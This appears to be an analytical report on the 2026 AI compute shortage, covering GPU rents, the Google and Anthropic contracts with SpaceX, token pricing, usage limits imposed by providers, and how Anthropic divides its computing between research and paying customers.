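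Sternstein writes for the venture firm a16z, which has invested in Ornn, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* explains. But he points out that the A100 and H100 have been below the line for longer than above it, so an owner who rented out H100s at market prices throughout has had some bad years as well as the good months of 2026. High rents show that a chip bought in 2023 is still useful, but they don't guarantee that a B300 bought at today's prices will earn back its cost, because its owner also has to get through the years after the shortage ends.

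### What Google pays SpaceX

Large contracts are usually private, but SpaceX had to describe one of its largest when it prepared to sell shares in June 2026. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal*. With 730 hours in an average month, the price is

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = about $11.46 per GPU-hour.

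This figure is a little too high for the GPUs alone, because Google is also renting CPUs, memory and other components. The filing does not name the GPU model. Robonomics' *SpaceX* argues that most of the chips at SpaceX's Colossus 2 site are GB200s and GB300s, and puts on-demand prices for the GB200 at roughly $9–11.

Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the older Colossus 1 site. Live in the Future calculates that this is $7.78 an hour for each of about 220,000 GPUs. Older hardware may explain most of the difference from Google's price, though Google also signed later, when rents were rising.

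When Google signed, the $11.46 it agreed to pay was more than twice the $4.95 that Ornn's index had shown for a B200 in late April, even though large customers normally get a discount. By late November the B300 was renting for $10.85, so Google's price no longer looked unusual. One reason to pay so much is that very few sellers can offer a large block of running machines at short notice. Google called the deal "bridge capacity" and said demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for business agents, had been higher than it expected.

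The exit terms also make the contract more like a short rental than its dates suggest. From the end of December, either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to News Ghana's *Google Rents AI Compute From SpaceX for US$920 Million*. Google would pay about $30 billion if it stayed until June 2029, but roughly $5.5 billion at the full rate if it left around the end of March 2027. Google can't count on keeping the capacity after that, because SpaceX can also end the contract.

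### How tokens can get cheaper while rents rise

The cost of producing tokens on a rented accelerator is

cost per million tokens = hourly price ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour.

An accelerator that produces 1,000 tokens a second makes 3.6 million an hour. At a rent of $4 an hour, a million tokens cost $1.11. If the rent is 50% higher, at $6 an hour, but the accelerator produces 3,000 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.56, about half as much.

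Software alone can make a larger difference than this. In one set of tests by SemiAnalysis, a B300 running the open model DeepSeek R1 produced about 1,000 tokens a second without three software improvements, about 8,000 with two of them and about 14,000 with all three. At the late-November rent of $10.85 an hour, a million tokens would cost $3.01, $0.38 and $0.22 respectively. A company using none of the improvements would therefore pay about 14 times as much for the same output as a company using all three.

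The formula assumes the machine is always busy. Real services have quiet hours and need to answer quickly, so their costs are higher. Under more realistic assumptions, Ornn's estimate for a dense model on a B200 rises from $0.16 to $0.39 per million output tokens.

Better software can also push rents up, because it makes an hour of accelerator time worth more. Suppose a developer produces 3.6 million tokens an hour and sells them for $2 per million, so each hour brings in $7.20. If it triples its output and halves its token price, the hour brings in $10.80. It can then afford a higher rent, and if its rivals have made the same improvement and machines are scarce, they will bid the rent up.

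AI developers seem able to afford high rental prices. SemiAnalysis reports that large blocks of capacity available soon cost up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion a year by selling access to their models from a gigawatt of GB300s. That estimate applies to a site with enough paying customers. Accelerators that developers use for research bring in no revenue directly.

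### How far token prices fell

OpenAI cut one of its prices by 80% in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20% in September, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI's cut was probably the one to its Luna model, which Tunguz, in *How Large is the AI Circle?*, puts at more than 80% and describes as an attempt to win customers. Yeni Şafak also cites figures from Morningstar, an investment research firm, that show the price of processing text fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to $0.50 in autumn 2026.

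Averages like this can fall without any company cutting a price. If half of all tokens cost $10 per million and half cost $1, the average is $5.50. If customers then move a tenth of all tokens from the expensive model to the cheap one, the average falls to $4.60. A similar shift happened in 2026, when the leading models' share of tokens fell from 53% in August to around 45% in early autumn, according to Tunguz, as companies switched to smaller models.

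The prices of the best models have not simply followed the cost of producing tokens. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* estimates that the cost per token falls tenfold with each hardware generation. Flagship prices, however, fell from $30 to $1.25, then rose to about $5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tunguz's *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (May 2026) also found that flagship prices had started to rise after a long fall, and suggested that OpenAI had been selling its flagship too cheaply.

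A developer may cut prices even when its costs haven't fallen, accepting a smaller profit or a loss to keep customers from moving to a rival or an open model. Wing VC, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Anthropic's margin on inference rose from about 38% to about 70% in a year, which means its inference cost per dollar of sales fell from about 62 cents to about 30. At least at Anthropic, lower costs seem to have allowed the price cut in September.

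### Price per token and cost per task

Customers want finished work, and its cost depends on the number of tokens as well as their price:

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task.

A company's AI bill can rise even as token prices fall, because agents can use far more tokens than chatbots. A chatbot that uses 100,000 tokens at $5 per million costs $0.50, while an agent that uses two million tokens at $1 per million costs $2. According to Tunguz's *How GPU Prices Can Double While AI Gets Cheaper*, agents have used more tokens than people since February 2026.

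Equally capable models can cost very different amounts per task. Tunguz compared leading models on an intelligence index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Three had the same score, but their average cost per task ranged from $1.99 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The program around the model also affects the cost, since it controls what the model reads and when it uses tools. Tunguz cites Berkeley research in which a better program cut the cost by 71% with no loss of accuracy. Customers can make such savings without waiting for token prices to fall.

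### Whether efficiency relieves the shortage

If software doubles the tokens each accelerator produces, the industry needs half as many accelerator-hours for the same work. But if the price of tokens halves as a result, customers have a reason to use more. If they use 50% more tokens, they need 25% fewer accelerator-hours than before, and the shortage eases. If they use three times as many, they need 50% more hours, and the shortage gets worse. Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

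The figures for 2026 don't show which case applies. Token use rose 50% between July and early autumn while prices fell 41%, according to Tunguz. Customers therefore spent about 11% less (1.5 × 0.59 ≈ 0.89), which looks like a weak response to cheaper tokens. Growth was much stronger over a longer period, with weekly use on the marketplace OpenRouter rising about 27-fold in a year, according to PyTorchKR's *a16z State of Markets II* (2026), a Korean summary of a16z's charts. Neither figure isolates the effect of price, because better models and new agents would have raised use even if prices had stayed the same.

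Forecasts of AI spending also depend on which usage figure is used. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, says that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace. That holds at OpenRouter's growth rate, since 27 times the tokens at a tenth of the price is 2.7 times the spending. But tokens on Google's API grew only about 4.6-fold in a year, and at that rate spending would fall by more than half. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's tokens, so Google's figure may be closer to the wider market.

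Rents are a more direct test of whether efficiency has relieved the shortage. They rose for most of 2026, even as token prices fell and Epoch AI's estimate of the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If efficiency alone had relieved the shortage, customers would have needed fewer machines and rents would have fallen. Demand for accelerator time must have grown faster than hardware and software together could supply it.

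Better models may explain more of this growth than cheaper tokens do. Tunguz found that every major model release between September 2025 and April 2026 came just before or during a jump in the price of renting a B200. Some of these matches are probably coincidence, because releases were so frequent. But customers also kept paying for flagship models when much cheaper ones were available.

Some of the heaviest users of AI have begun to economise. Among the 1% of companies that spend the most on it, spending fell 9.7% in August, to $7,205 per employee per month. If other companies do the same, efficiency gains could start to free up machines instead of being used up by new work.

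## How providers ration use when capacity runs short

When AI companies run short of capacity, they often limit customers' use instead of charging them more. In spring 2026 Anthropic tightened its limits at busy hours, OpenAI announced the closure of its video app, GitHub stopped accepting new Copilot subscribers, and Google turned down part of an order from Meta. Some of these companies also wanted to stop losing money on their heaviest users. In May, Anthropic doubled some of its limits on the same day it rented a whole data centre, which is the clearest sign that capacity mattered.

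### Forms of rationing

Rationing divides scarce capacity by rules instead of by price. AI companies and cloud providers use several kinds of rule, often at once.

| Form | How it works |
|---|---|
| Usage limit | Each customer gets a fixed amount of use per session, day or week |
| Peak-hour limit | The same request uses up more of the allowance at busy times |
| Queue | Customers wait their turn, whether seconds for an answer or months for a GPU |
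| Closed sign-ups | Existing customers keep the service, but new ones can't join |
| Withdrawn product | The provider drops a product and gives its accelerators to others |
| Priority tier | Some customers get capacity before others |
| Minimum order | The seller deals only with customers who rent many chips or sign for a long time |

Outages also reduce use, but without any rule about who loses access. When more requests arrive than the machines can handle, some fail regardless of how much the customer pays.

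### Why providers don't simply raise prices

Raising the price of a flat subscription is a poor way to reduce use, because the people who leave are often those who use the service least. Suppose 900 light users each need one unit of capacity and 100 heavy users each need 20. Together they need 2,900 units, but the provider has only 2,000. If a price rise makes 300 light users leave, the remaining users still need 2,600. If the provider instead limits each person to 11 units, the total falls to 2,000 and only the heavy users are affected.

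Charging by the token discourages heavy use more directly, and some companies moved towards it in the spring. OpenAI began billing businesses by the token for Codex, its coding tool, in early April, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Windsurf, a rival coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas and sold extra use at API prices.

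A price rise that applies all day also discourages use at night, when some machines may already be idle. Peak-hour limits instead encourage customers to shift their use to quieter times. If customers want 120 units at midday and 60 at night, and the provider can supply 100 at a time, moving 20 units from midday to night would end the shortage.

Providers also worry about losing customers to rivals. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own payments for computing are fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Yeni Şafak puts the computing commitments Anthropic has made since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. Limits and outages drive customers away. David Hsu, founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down.

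AI developers could avoid much of this by buying more capacity than they expect to need, but they often have to order it before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks it is better to lose customers for a while than to overestimate demand and go bankrupt, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*.

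Cloud companies whose GPUs are committed under old contracts can only charge new customers more or turn them away. Digital Today reported that many start-ups' contracts were ending in spring 2026, which let the companies raise prices or offer the GPUs to other customers.

### Limits that save money

Some limits have more to do with cost than with capacity. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high’* argues that AI companies can't subsidise their users forever and will have to tighten limits or raise prices. Musk said in November 2026 that he had reduced use of Grok Bot, an AI agent, because it cost too much to run for the revenue it brought in.

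Providers have tightened other limits for different reasons, or without explaining why. In November some ChatGPT subscribers began to reach their limits up to 40% faster. OpenAI said it had mistakenly undercharged for its new models and had corrected this, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported that in December a user of Google's most expensive AI plan calculated that the weekly allowance had fallen from about 2,200 units to 1,300. Google had not explained the reduction.

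Peak-hour limits suggest that a company is short of machines, because one that mainly wanted to save money would probably limit total use over a week or a month. A company short of machines would probably relax its limits when new capacity arrives. It would probably also turn away customers who pay for everything they use, which a company trying to reduce losses would have no reason to do.

The two motives overlap during a shortage. By the time Grok Bot's limits fell, Musk's SpaceX had contracts to rent more than 300,000 GPUs to Anthropic and Google. If SpaceX could also have rented out the machines that ran the bot, keeping them for the bot cost it lost rental income as well as electricity.

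### Anthropic's limits and outages

Anthropic first tried to move customers to quieter times by doubling their five-hour usage allowance outside peak hours from March 13th to 28th (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). Peak hours were 5 to 11am Pacific time on weekdays, when it is morning on the American east coast and afternoon in Britain.

In late March Anthropic also made the five-hour allowance run out faster during those hours, which total 30 a week. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer at the company, wrote on X that the change was meant "to manage growing demand for Claude", according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that he expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan were the most affected, while only about 2% of those on the largest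 Max plan would notice much difference.

Weekly limits stayed the same, so Anthropic was mainly restricting when people used Claude. This saves little money but helps a great deal if there are too few machines for a few hours a day. The extra off-peak use also makes saving money an unlikely motive, though Anthropic may have hoped it would attract new customers.

Claude was also unreliable. Its API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to April 8th, The Decoder reported, or down for about 23 hours. Established cloud companies usually aim for 99.99%, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. API customers pay by the token, so Anthropic lost revenue whenever it could not serve them.

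Faulty software may have caused some of the outages, but in April Anthropic said that rapid growth was straining its infrastructure and had made Claude less reliable for subscribers, especially at peak hours. Its annualised revenue had risen from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. According to *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Amodei told developers in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth but had seen closer to 80-fold.

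Anthropic's finances also suggest that loss-making subscriptions were not its main problem. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 88 cents a year earlier. If that average also applies to the API, a subscriber paying $100 a month would have to use about $670 worth of tokens at API prices before Anthropic lost money on serving them. Some heavy users probably did, so limits on them may have saved money.

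### What happened when Anthropic rented Colossus 1

On May 6th Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. In Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company made three changes that took effect the same day:

- It doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans.
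- It ended the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max subscribers.
- It raised the limits on API use of its Opus models.

Amodei said that the deal with SpaceX was intended to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). The increase is the best test of whether a lack of capacity caused the limits, because a company that had set them to save money would have had little reason to relax them while taking on a bill of $1.25 billion a month. The higher API limits are also consistent with a shortage, since API customers already paid for what they used.

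But Anthropic raised the limits before most of the site's GPUs could have been available. It expected to get the capacity "within the month", and SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes the capacity as increasing in May and June. Anthropic may have been willing to run its existing machines closer to their maximum for a few weeks because it knew more were coming. It also expected a significant number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips between April and June, and it credited the higher limits to its other computing deals as well as the one with SpaceX. So we can't tell how much of the change was due to Colossus 1.

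Anthropic also needed to win back programmers. Gergely had reported complaints that Claude Code had got worse, that Anthropic had banned company accounts without warning, and that one customer had lost access to Claude Code days after buying a $20 subscription. He suggested that a capacity shortage might explain all of these, but had no direct evidence. Anthropic announced the higher limits at its developer conference, so it may have chosen the date partly for publicity.

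The announcement did not mention weekly limits. If these stayed the same, subscribers could do more in a busy afternoon, but those who already used up their weekly allowance could do no more over the week. The episode is good evidence that a lack of capacity caused the peak-hour limits, but it provides little evidence about the cause of the weekly ones, which may also protect Anthropic from customers who cost more to serve than they pay.

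Anthropic's shortage continued after Colossus 1. By October the company had agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month but was still struggling to get enough computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. In its share prospectus that month, Anthropic said it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment".

### GitHub's pause on Copilot sign-ups

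Cost was a much larger factor at GitHub, which Microsoft owns. On April 20th it stopped accepting new subscribers to the Student, Pro and Pro+ versions of Copilot. GitHub (2026) said it wanted to protect service quality for existing customers. They could still move to a more expensive plan, and the free version stayed open to everyone.

GitHub had already paused free trials of Copilot Pro on April 10th, but GitHub (2026) said at the time that this was because of abuse. Paid subscriptions were still available then, so the two pauses should not count as the same response to a shortage.

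In a longer post about the April 20th changes, GitHub gave both capacity and cost as reasons. Agents were running for longer and in parallel, using far more computing than the original plans allowed for. Session limits were mainly meant to prevent overload at peak times. Weekly limits were a response to long-running requests with "prohibitively high costs". It had become common for a handful of requests to cost more than the monthly price of a plan. GitHub also removed Anthropic's Opus models from the Pro plan.

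GitHub began to reopen sign-ups for individual Copilot plans on June 17th, according to its *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026). Copilot had started charging by use that month, so new subscribers were much less likely to lose GitHub money. This suggests that the old prices were at least as important as a lack of machines in GitHub's decision to close sign-ups. But GitHub reopened the plans gradually over a couple of weeks and warned that some might not be available at first, so it may still have been worried about capacity.

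### OpenAI's closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24th that it would close Sora, its app for making short videos. The app was to shut on April 26th and the API in September. A spokesperson linked the decision to the company's narrower focus and its growing need for computing power, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). The Sora team would keep researching how to simulate the physical world for robotics.

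OpenAI cut Sora, which cost about $1 million a day to run, to free up resources, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). If all of that money went on GPUs, it would have paid for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at April's market rent of $4.08 an hour each. Meanwhile, use of OpenAI's API grew from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for capacity available soon, and that the company was having to shelve projects for lack of it.

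OpenAI might have closed Sora even without a shortage. The app had once topped Apple's download chart, but its downloads had fallen 45% by January (Axios, *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Field (2026) wrote in *Why OpenAI killed Sora* that the app used a huge amount of computing without earning enough to justify it and had fallen behind rival video models. The closure ended a planned partnership in which Disney was to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The shortage gave OpenAI more reason to close Sora, because its chips could do more valuable work elsewhere, but a popular and profitable app would probably have survived.

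### Google's refusal of part of Meta's order

Google told Meta around March that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, the Financial Times reported on June 28th. The shortfall delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Other Google customers were affected too, but less than Meta, whose demand was exceptionally high. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, which relied on unnamed sources, and both companies declined to comment to the Financial Times.

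Google has not given a public reason for refusing Meta. But Pichai told investors in April that Google's cloud revenue "would have been higher if we were able to meet that demand" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *Google*). Google's deal in June to rent GPUs from SpaceX also points to a shortage.

Loss-making subscriptions can't explain this case, because Meta was trying to buy capacity on a large scale, not to get more out of a flat monthly plan. Google may still have had other reasons, since Meta is a competitor and Google could have chosen to keep the machines for its own products or other customers. But it would have had less need to choose if it had enough capacity for everyone.

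The restrictions were still in place in late June. Meta told its staff to use tokens more efficiently, though it was also trying to reduce its AI spending overall. It was moving some work to its own model, Muse Spark, according to The Next Web (2026). Few of Google's other customers could replace Gemini with a model of their own.

### Who waits longest

AI companies often restrict free users first. After a surge in demand in November 2025, Google reduced free use of Gemini 3 and promised to restore it as it added capacity, according to CiOL's *Google Restricts Free Access to Gemini 3 Pro, Citing Demand Surge*. Anthropic's peak-hour limits also affected its cheaper plans more.

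Start-ups had the most trouble renting GPUs. The Information reported on April 24th that Microsoft and other clouds were giving GPUs to their own teams and larger customers, leaving smaller companies to compete for the rest at higher prices. Even start-ups backed by investors such as Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz were struggling. Microsoft did not immediately respond to questions about the report, according to MT Newswires' *Market Chatter* (2026).

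Microsoft ranks its customers and gives priority to about 1,000 of the largest, according to a summary of the story by 张. The next group has its own sales representatives, and the smallest companies buy through distributors. A customer who wanted Nvidia's Blackwell chips had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year, which comes to about $32 million at $3.70 per chip per hour. Older chips had no such minimum in this account, but customers still waited weeks or months for them.

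Microsoft also took GPUs away from pay-as-you-go customers and start-ups using free credits if they left them idle, sometimes for only a few hours. This puts idle machines back into use, but it is hard on a small research team that trains a model for a day and then spends two days studying the results.

The image-generation start-up Krea rented several hundred Blackwell chips in autumn 2025 for $2.80 an hour, on a six-month contract. When it wanted more in the spring, some sales representatives stopped answering its calls, and others asked for much higher prices and a three-year commitment. It eventually signed for one year at $3.70 an hour, 32% more than before. Krea could still get chips if it paid enough, so this market combined higher prices with rationing.

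Waiting lists make the shortage look larger than it is. Lightning AI, which rents out GPUs, had about 40,000 of them running and requests from about 40 customers for roughly 400,000 more. Some of those customers had probably asked several providers for the same machines. But SemiAnalysis struggled to find a cluster of only 64 H100s or H200s, as half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to start up before August or September, and some companies were subletting part of what they had.

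General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, surveyed its start-ups about their access to GPUs and considered setting up a shared pool or negotiating with cloud companies on their behalf. Collide, which makes AI agents for the oil and gas industry, was thinking of spending about $500,000 on its own GPUs and renting space for them in a data centre. Its founder, Collin McLelland, expected this to cost more than renting GPUs at first but less over several years. Owning the chips would also prevent a cloud company from giving them to a bigger customer.

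## How developers divide capacity between research and customers

Anthropic limited how much its customers could use Claude at busy hours while it used most of its computing for other work. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and at most 27% of that went to serving paying customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and its own staff's use of Claude. The shortage its customers faced therefore depended partly on how Anthropic divided its computing capacity.

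The figures became public because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26th and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so these figures are more reliable than most statements about capacity. But the third-quarter accounts are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

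### Where the computing went

Anthropic reports its revenue, its total spending on computing and its cost of revenue, which is the cost of running Claude for paying customers. Tom's Hardware used these figures to estimate how much Anthropic spends on other computing.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic |
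| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic |
| Free use of Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

The last row is what remains after subtracting paid and free use from the total. It is a minimum because the figure for free use is a maximum.

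Serving customers took a smaller share of computing as the shortage got worse. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 2.3 times as much on serving customers as a year earlier, but about five times as much on research and internal use. Of the extra $6.6 billion it spent on computing, only about $1.4 billion, or a fifth, went to serving paying customers. If serving had kept its 2025 share of 44%, Anthropic would have spent $3.9 billion on it, about 65% more than it did.

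Spending is only a rough guide to the amount of hardware, because Anthropic uses four families of chips and pays different prices for them. Price differences would still have to be very large to explain the whole change.

### Revenue per dollar of computing

Anthropic took in $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing of all kinds in the first quarter of 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware gives both figures, which follow from Anthropic's accounts. Hindustan Times (2026) reported the same change as a fall in computing spending from 251% of sales to 48%. The figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra.

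Anthropic links the rise to buying most of its capacity 12–18 months ahead. Its capacity in any quarter was nearly fixed, so when demand jumped, sales rose much faster than costs. Anthropic also credits better models, which made its technology cheaper to develop and serve.

We would expect the ratio to rise in a shortage, because each machine earns more when customers compete for it. But the ratio would also rise if Anthropic had ordered too many machines in 2025 and was only now using them fully. The outages and peak-hour limits of spring 2026 make that explanation unlikely for that period.

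### The claim that demand exceeds computing

In both versions of the prospectus, Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute". The claim rests on three premises:

1. At current prices, customers want to use Claude more than Anthropic can serve them.
2. Anthropic can't get enough extra machines in time at a price worth paying.
3. The machines it uses for research are not available to customers.

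Anthropic's decision to relax its limits when it rented Colossus 1 is good evidence that customers wanted more.

Anthropic also struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), which cited reports on a leaked version of the prospectus. The company could afford more capacity. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised more than $100 billion in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

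But some computing capacity was available at a higher price. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its computing bill, on capacity under short-term commitments, which it says costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Supply was therefore limited partly by price, and Anthropic could probably have served more customers if it had accepted a lower profit.

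The premise about research is the weakest, because how much computing research gets is more a decision than a physical limit. Anthropic manages its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose the split. If the machines are shared, it can move at least some of them from research to customers. Some research can also wait. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

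Developers cannot move machines freely between research and customers. A large training run needs thousands of connected accelerators for weeks, so lending them to customers for a few hours each day would interrupt it. Customer demand also varies by time of day. Suppose a developer has 100 machines, and customers use 45 of them for 12 busy hours and nine for the other 12. Customers then get 27% of the machines on average, about the same as Anthropic's share by cost. Cutting research's use of its 91 machines at night would not help a customer who reaches a limit at midday, but some of the 55 machines research has at midday could serve customers.

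So Anthropic's claim seems true of the capacity it had left after research. Customers would have faced a smaller shortage, or perhaps none for a time, if research had taken less.

### What another dollar of serving would earn

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, which works out to $6.84 of revenue for each dollar spent. If additional spending on customers had brought in revenue at the same rate, moving a tenth of its spending on research and internal computing to customers, or about $593 million, would have raised revenue for the six months by $4.1 billion, or a quarter.

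That calculation uses an average, while the decision depends on what the next dollar would earn. The two can differ a great deal:

- Subscriptions provided 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A subscriber who does more within a plan's allowance pays nothing extra.
- The customers Anthropic already serves may be the ones who value Claude most. It might have to offer lower prices to sell much more, and existing customers would probably get the lower prices too.
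- Extra machines cost more than average if Anthropic has to rent them at short notice.

If the customers still waiting would pay half as much for each unit of computing, a dollar's worth of machines moved from research would earn $3.42 instead of $6.84. If Anthropic left research alone and served those same customers by renting extra machines at twice its usual price, each dollar spent on them would earn $1.71. If no customers were waiting, the added capacity would earn nothing.

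An extra dollar spent on serving capacity might also earn close to the average return. The other 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, so Anthropic loses a sale at full price when one of their requests fails. The return on more serving capacity was probably high during the worst hours of spring 2026, but it may have been close to zero at three in the morning.

Anthropic would not keep all of the extra revenue. Sales, marketing and payments to partners took 19% of its revenue in the first half, partly because nearly half of its sales went through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic could charge $6.84 for a dollar's worth of computing only because it had paid for earlier research. If it had stopped training models in 2024, few customers would pay that much today.

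### Why a developer might still favour research

A developer earns more now by giving customers more computing, while research brings in money later, if at all. The choice depends on how much the developer expects to lose by falling behind. Suppose moving $593 million of computing from research to customers would delay Anthropic's next model by a month and cost it 5% of a year's sales, or $3.4 billion at the third quarter's pace of about $68 billion a year. If the extra computing for customers earned the average $6.84 per dollar, it would bring in $4.1 billion, more than the delay would cost. If it earned $3.42 per dollar, it would bring in only $2.0 billion, and Anthropic would do better to continue the research.

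Falling behind could be expensive for Anthropic. Many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could leave within weeks of a rival releasing a better model, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

Research can also increase the capacity available to customers. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. The price per token fell by 20%, which implies that the model used about 25% fewer tokens per task (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75). If each token needs as much computing as before, the same machines can complete a third more tasks. Anthropic would have had to spend about $800 million more on serving in the first half of the year to get the same increase by buying hardware.

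Another argument for giving capacity to research is that AI now does much of it. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Anthropic also said in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to the newsletter thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's business plan centres on using AI to improve AI, and the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

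If that is right, an hour of computing becomes more valuable to researchers as the models improve, and the case for giving it to customers gets weaker. Internal use also competes with customers more directly than training does. An Anthropic engineer who uses an agent on the company's own code needs the same kind of inference as a paying customer, probably during the same working day. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its $5.93 billion or more went on internal use and how much on training.

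These arguments warrant some caution. A company that wants shareholders to pay for research has good reason to call it essential, and its researchers have good reason to ask for more machines than they need. Much of the research may also produce nothing. But outside investors seem willing to fund it. They valued Anthropic at around $1.5 trillion in November, which would make little sense if they expected it only to keep selling its current models.

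### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders know less about how it divides its computing. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that the journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited results for 2025 public and that the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI and Anthropic spent similar amounts that year relative to their revenue. OpenAI had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue, while Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion on revenue of almost $4.6 billion, or about $2.76 per dollar.

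Close to half of OpenAI's costs were payments to Microsoft, then its largest supplier of computing. Computing and infrastructure made up 58% of Anthropic's operating expenses. The payments to Microsoft don't measure all of OpenAI's computing or separate research from customers, so we can't calculate an OpenAI equivalent of Anthropic's 27%.

OpenAI seems to have faced the same trade-off in the spring, when it closed Sora to customers but kept the team's research going.

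### Why Anthropic's growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only 47% from the second to the third, as Shetti and Basil reported in *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*. Some of the quarterly figures below are differences between totals Anthropic reported for longer periods.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing |
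|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | $2.9 billion | $0.69 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Growth of 47% is about what Anthropic had at the end of 2025, so the first half of 2026 looks like the exception. But the increase in quarterly revenue also fell in dollar terms, from $6.8 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, so the company's larger size does not fully explain the slowdown.

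The newsletter Understanding AI (2026) calls the cause of the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. A lack of capacity, weaker demand and stronger competitors would each produce different evidence.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Lack of capacity | Revenue grows about as fast as capacity. Anthropic pays high prices for extra machines and has little reason to cut its own prices. |
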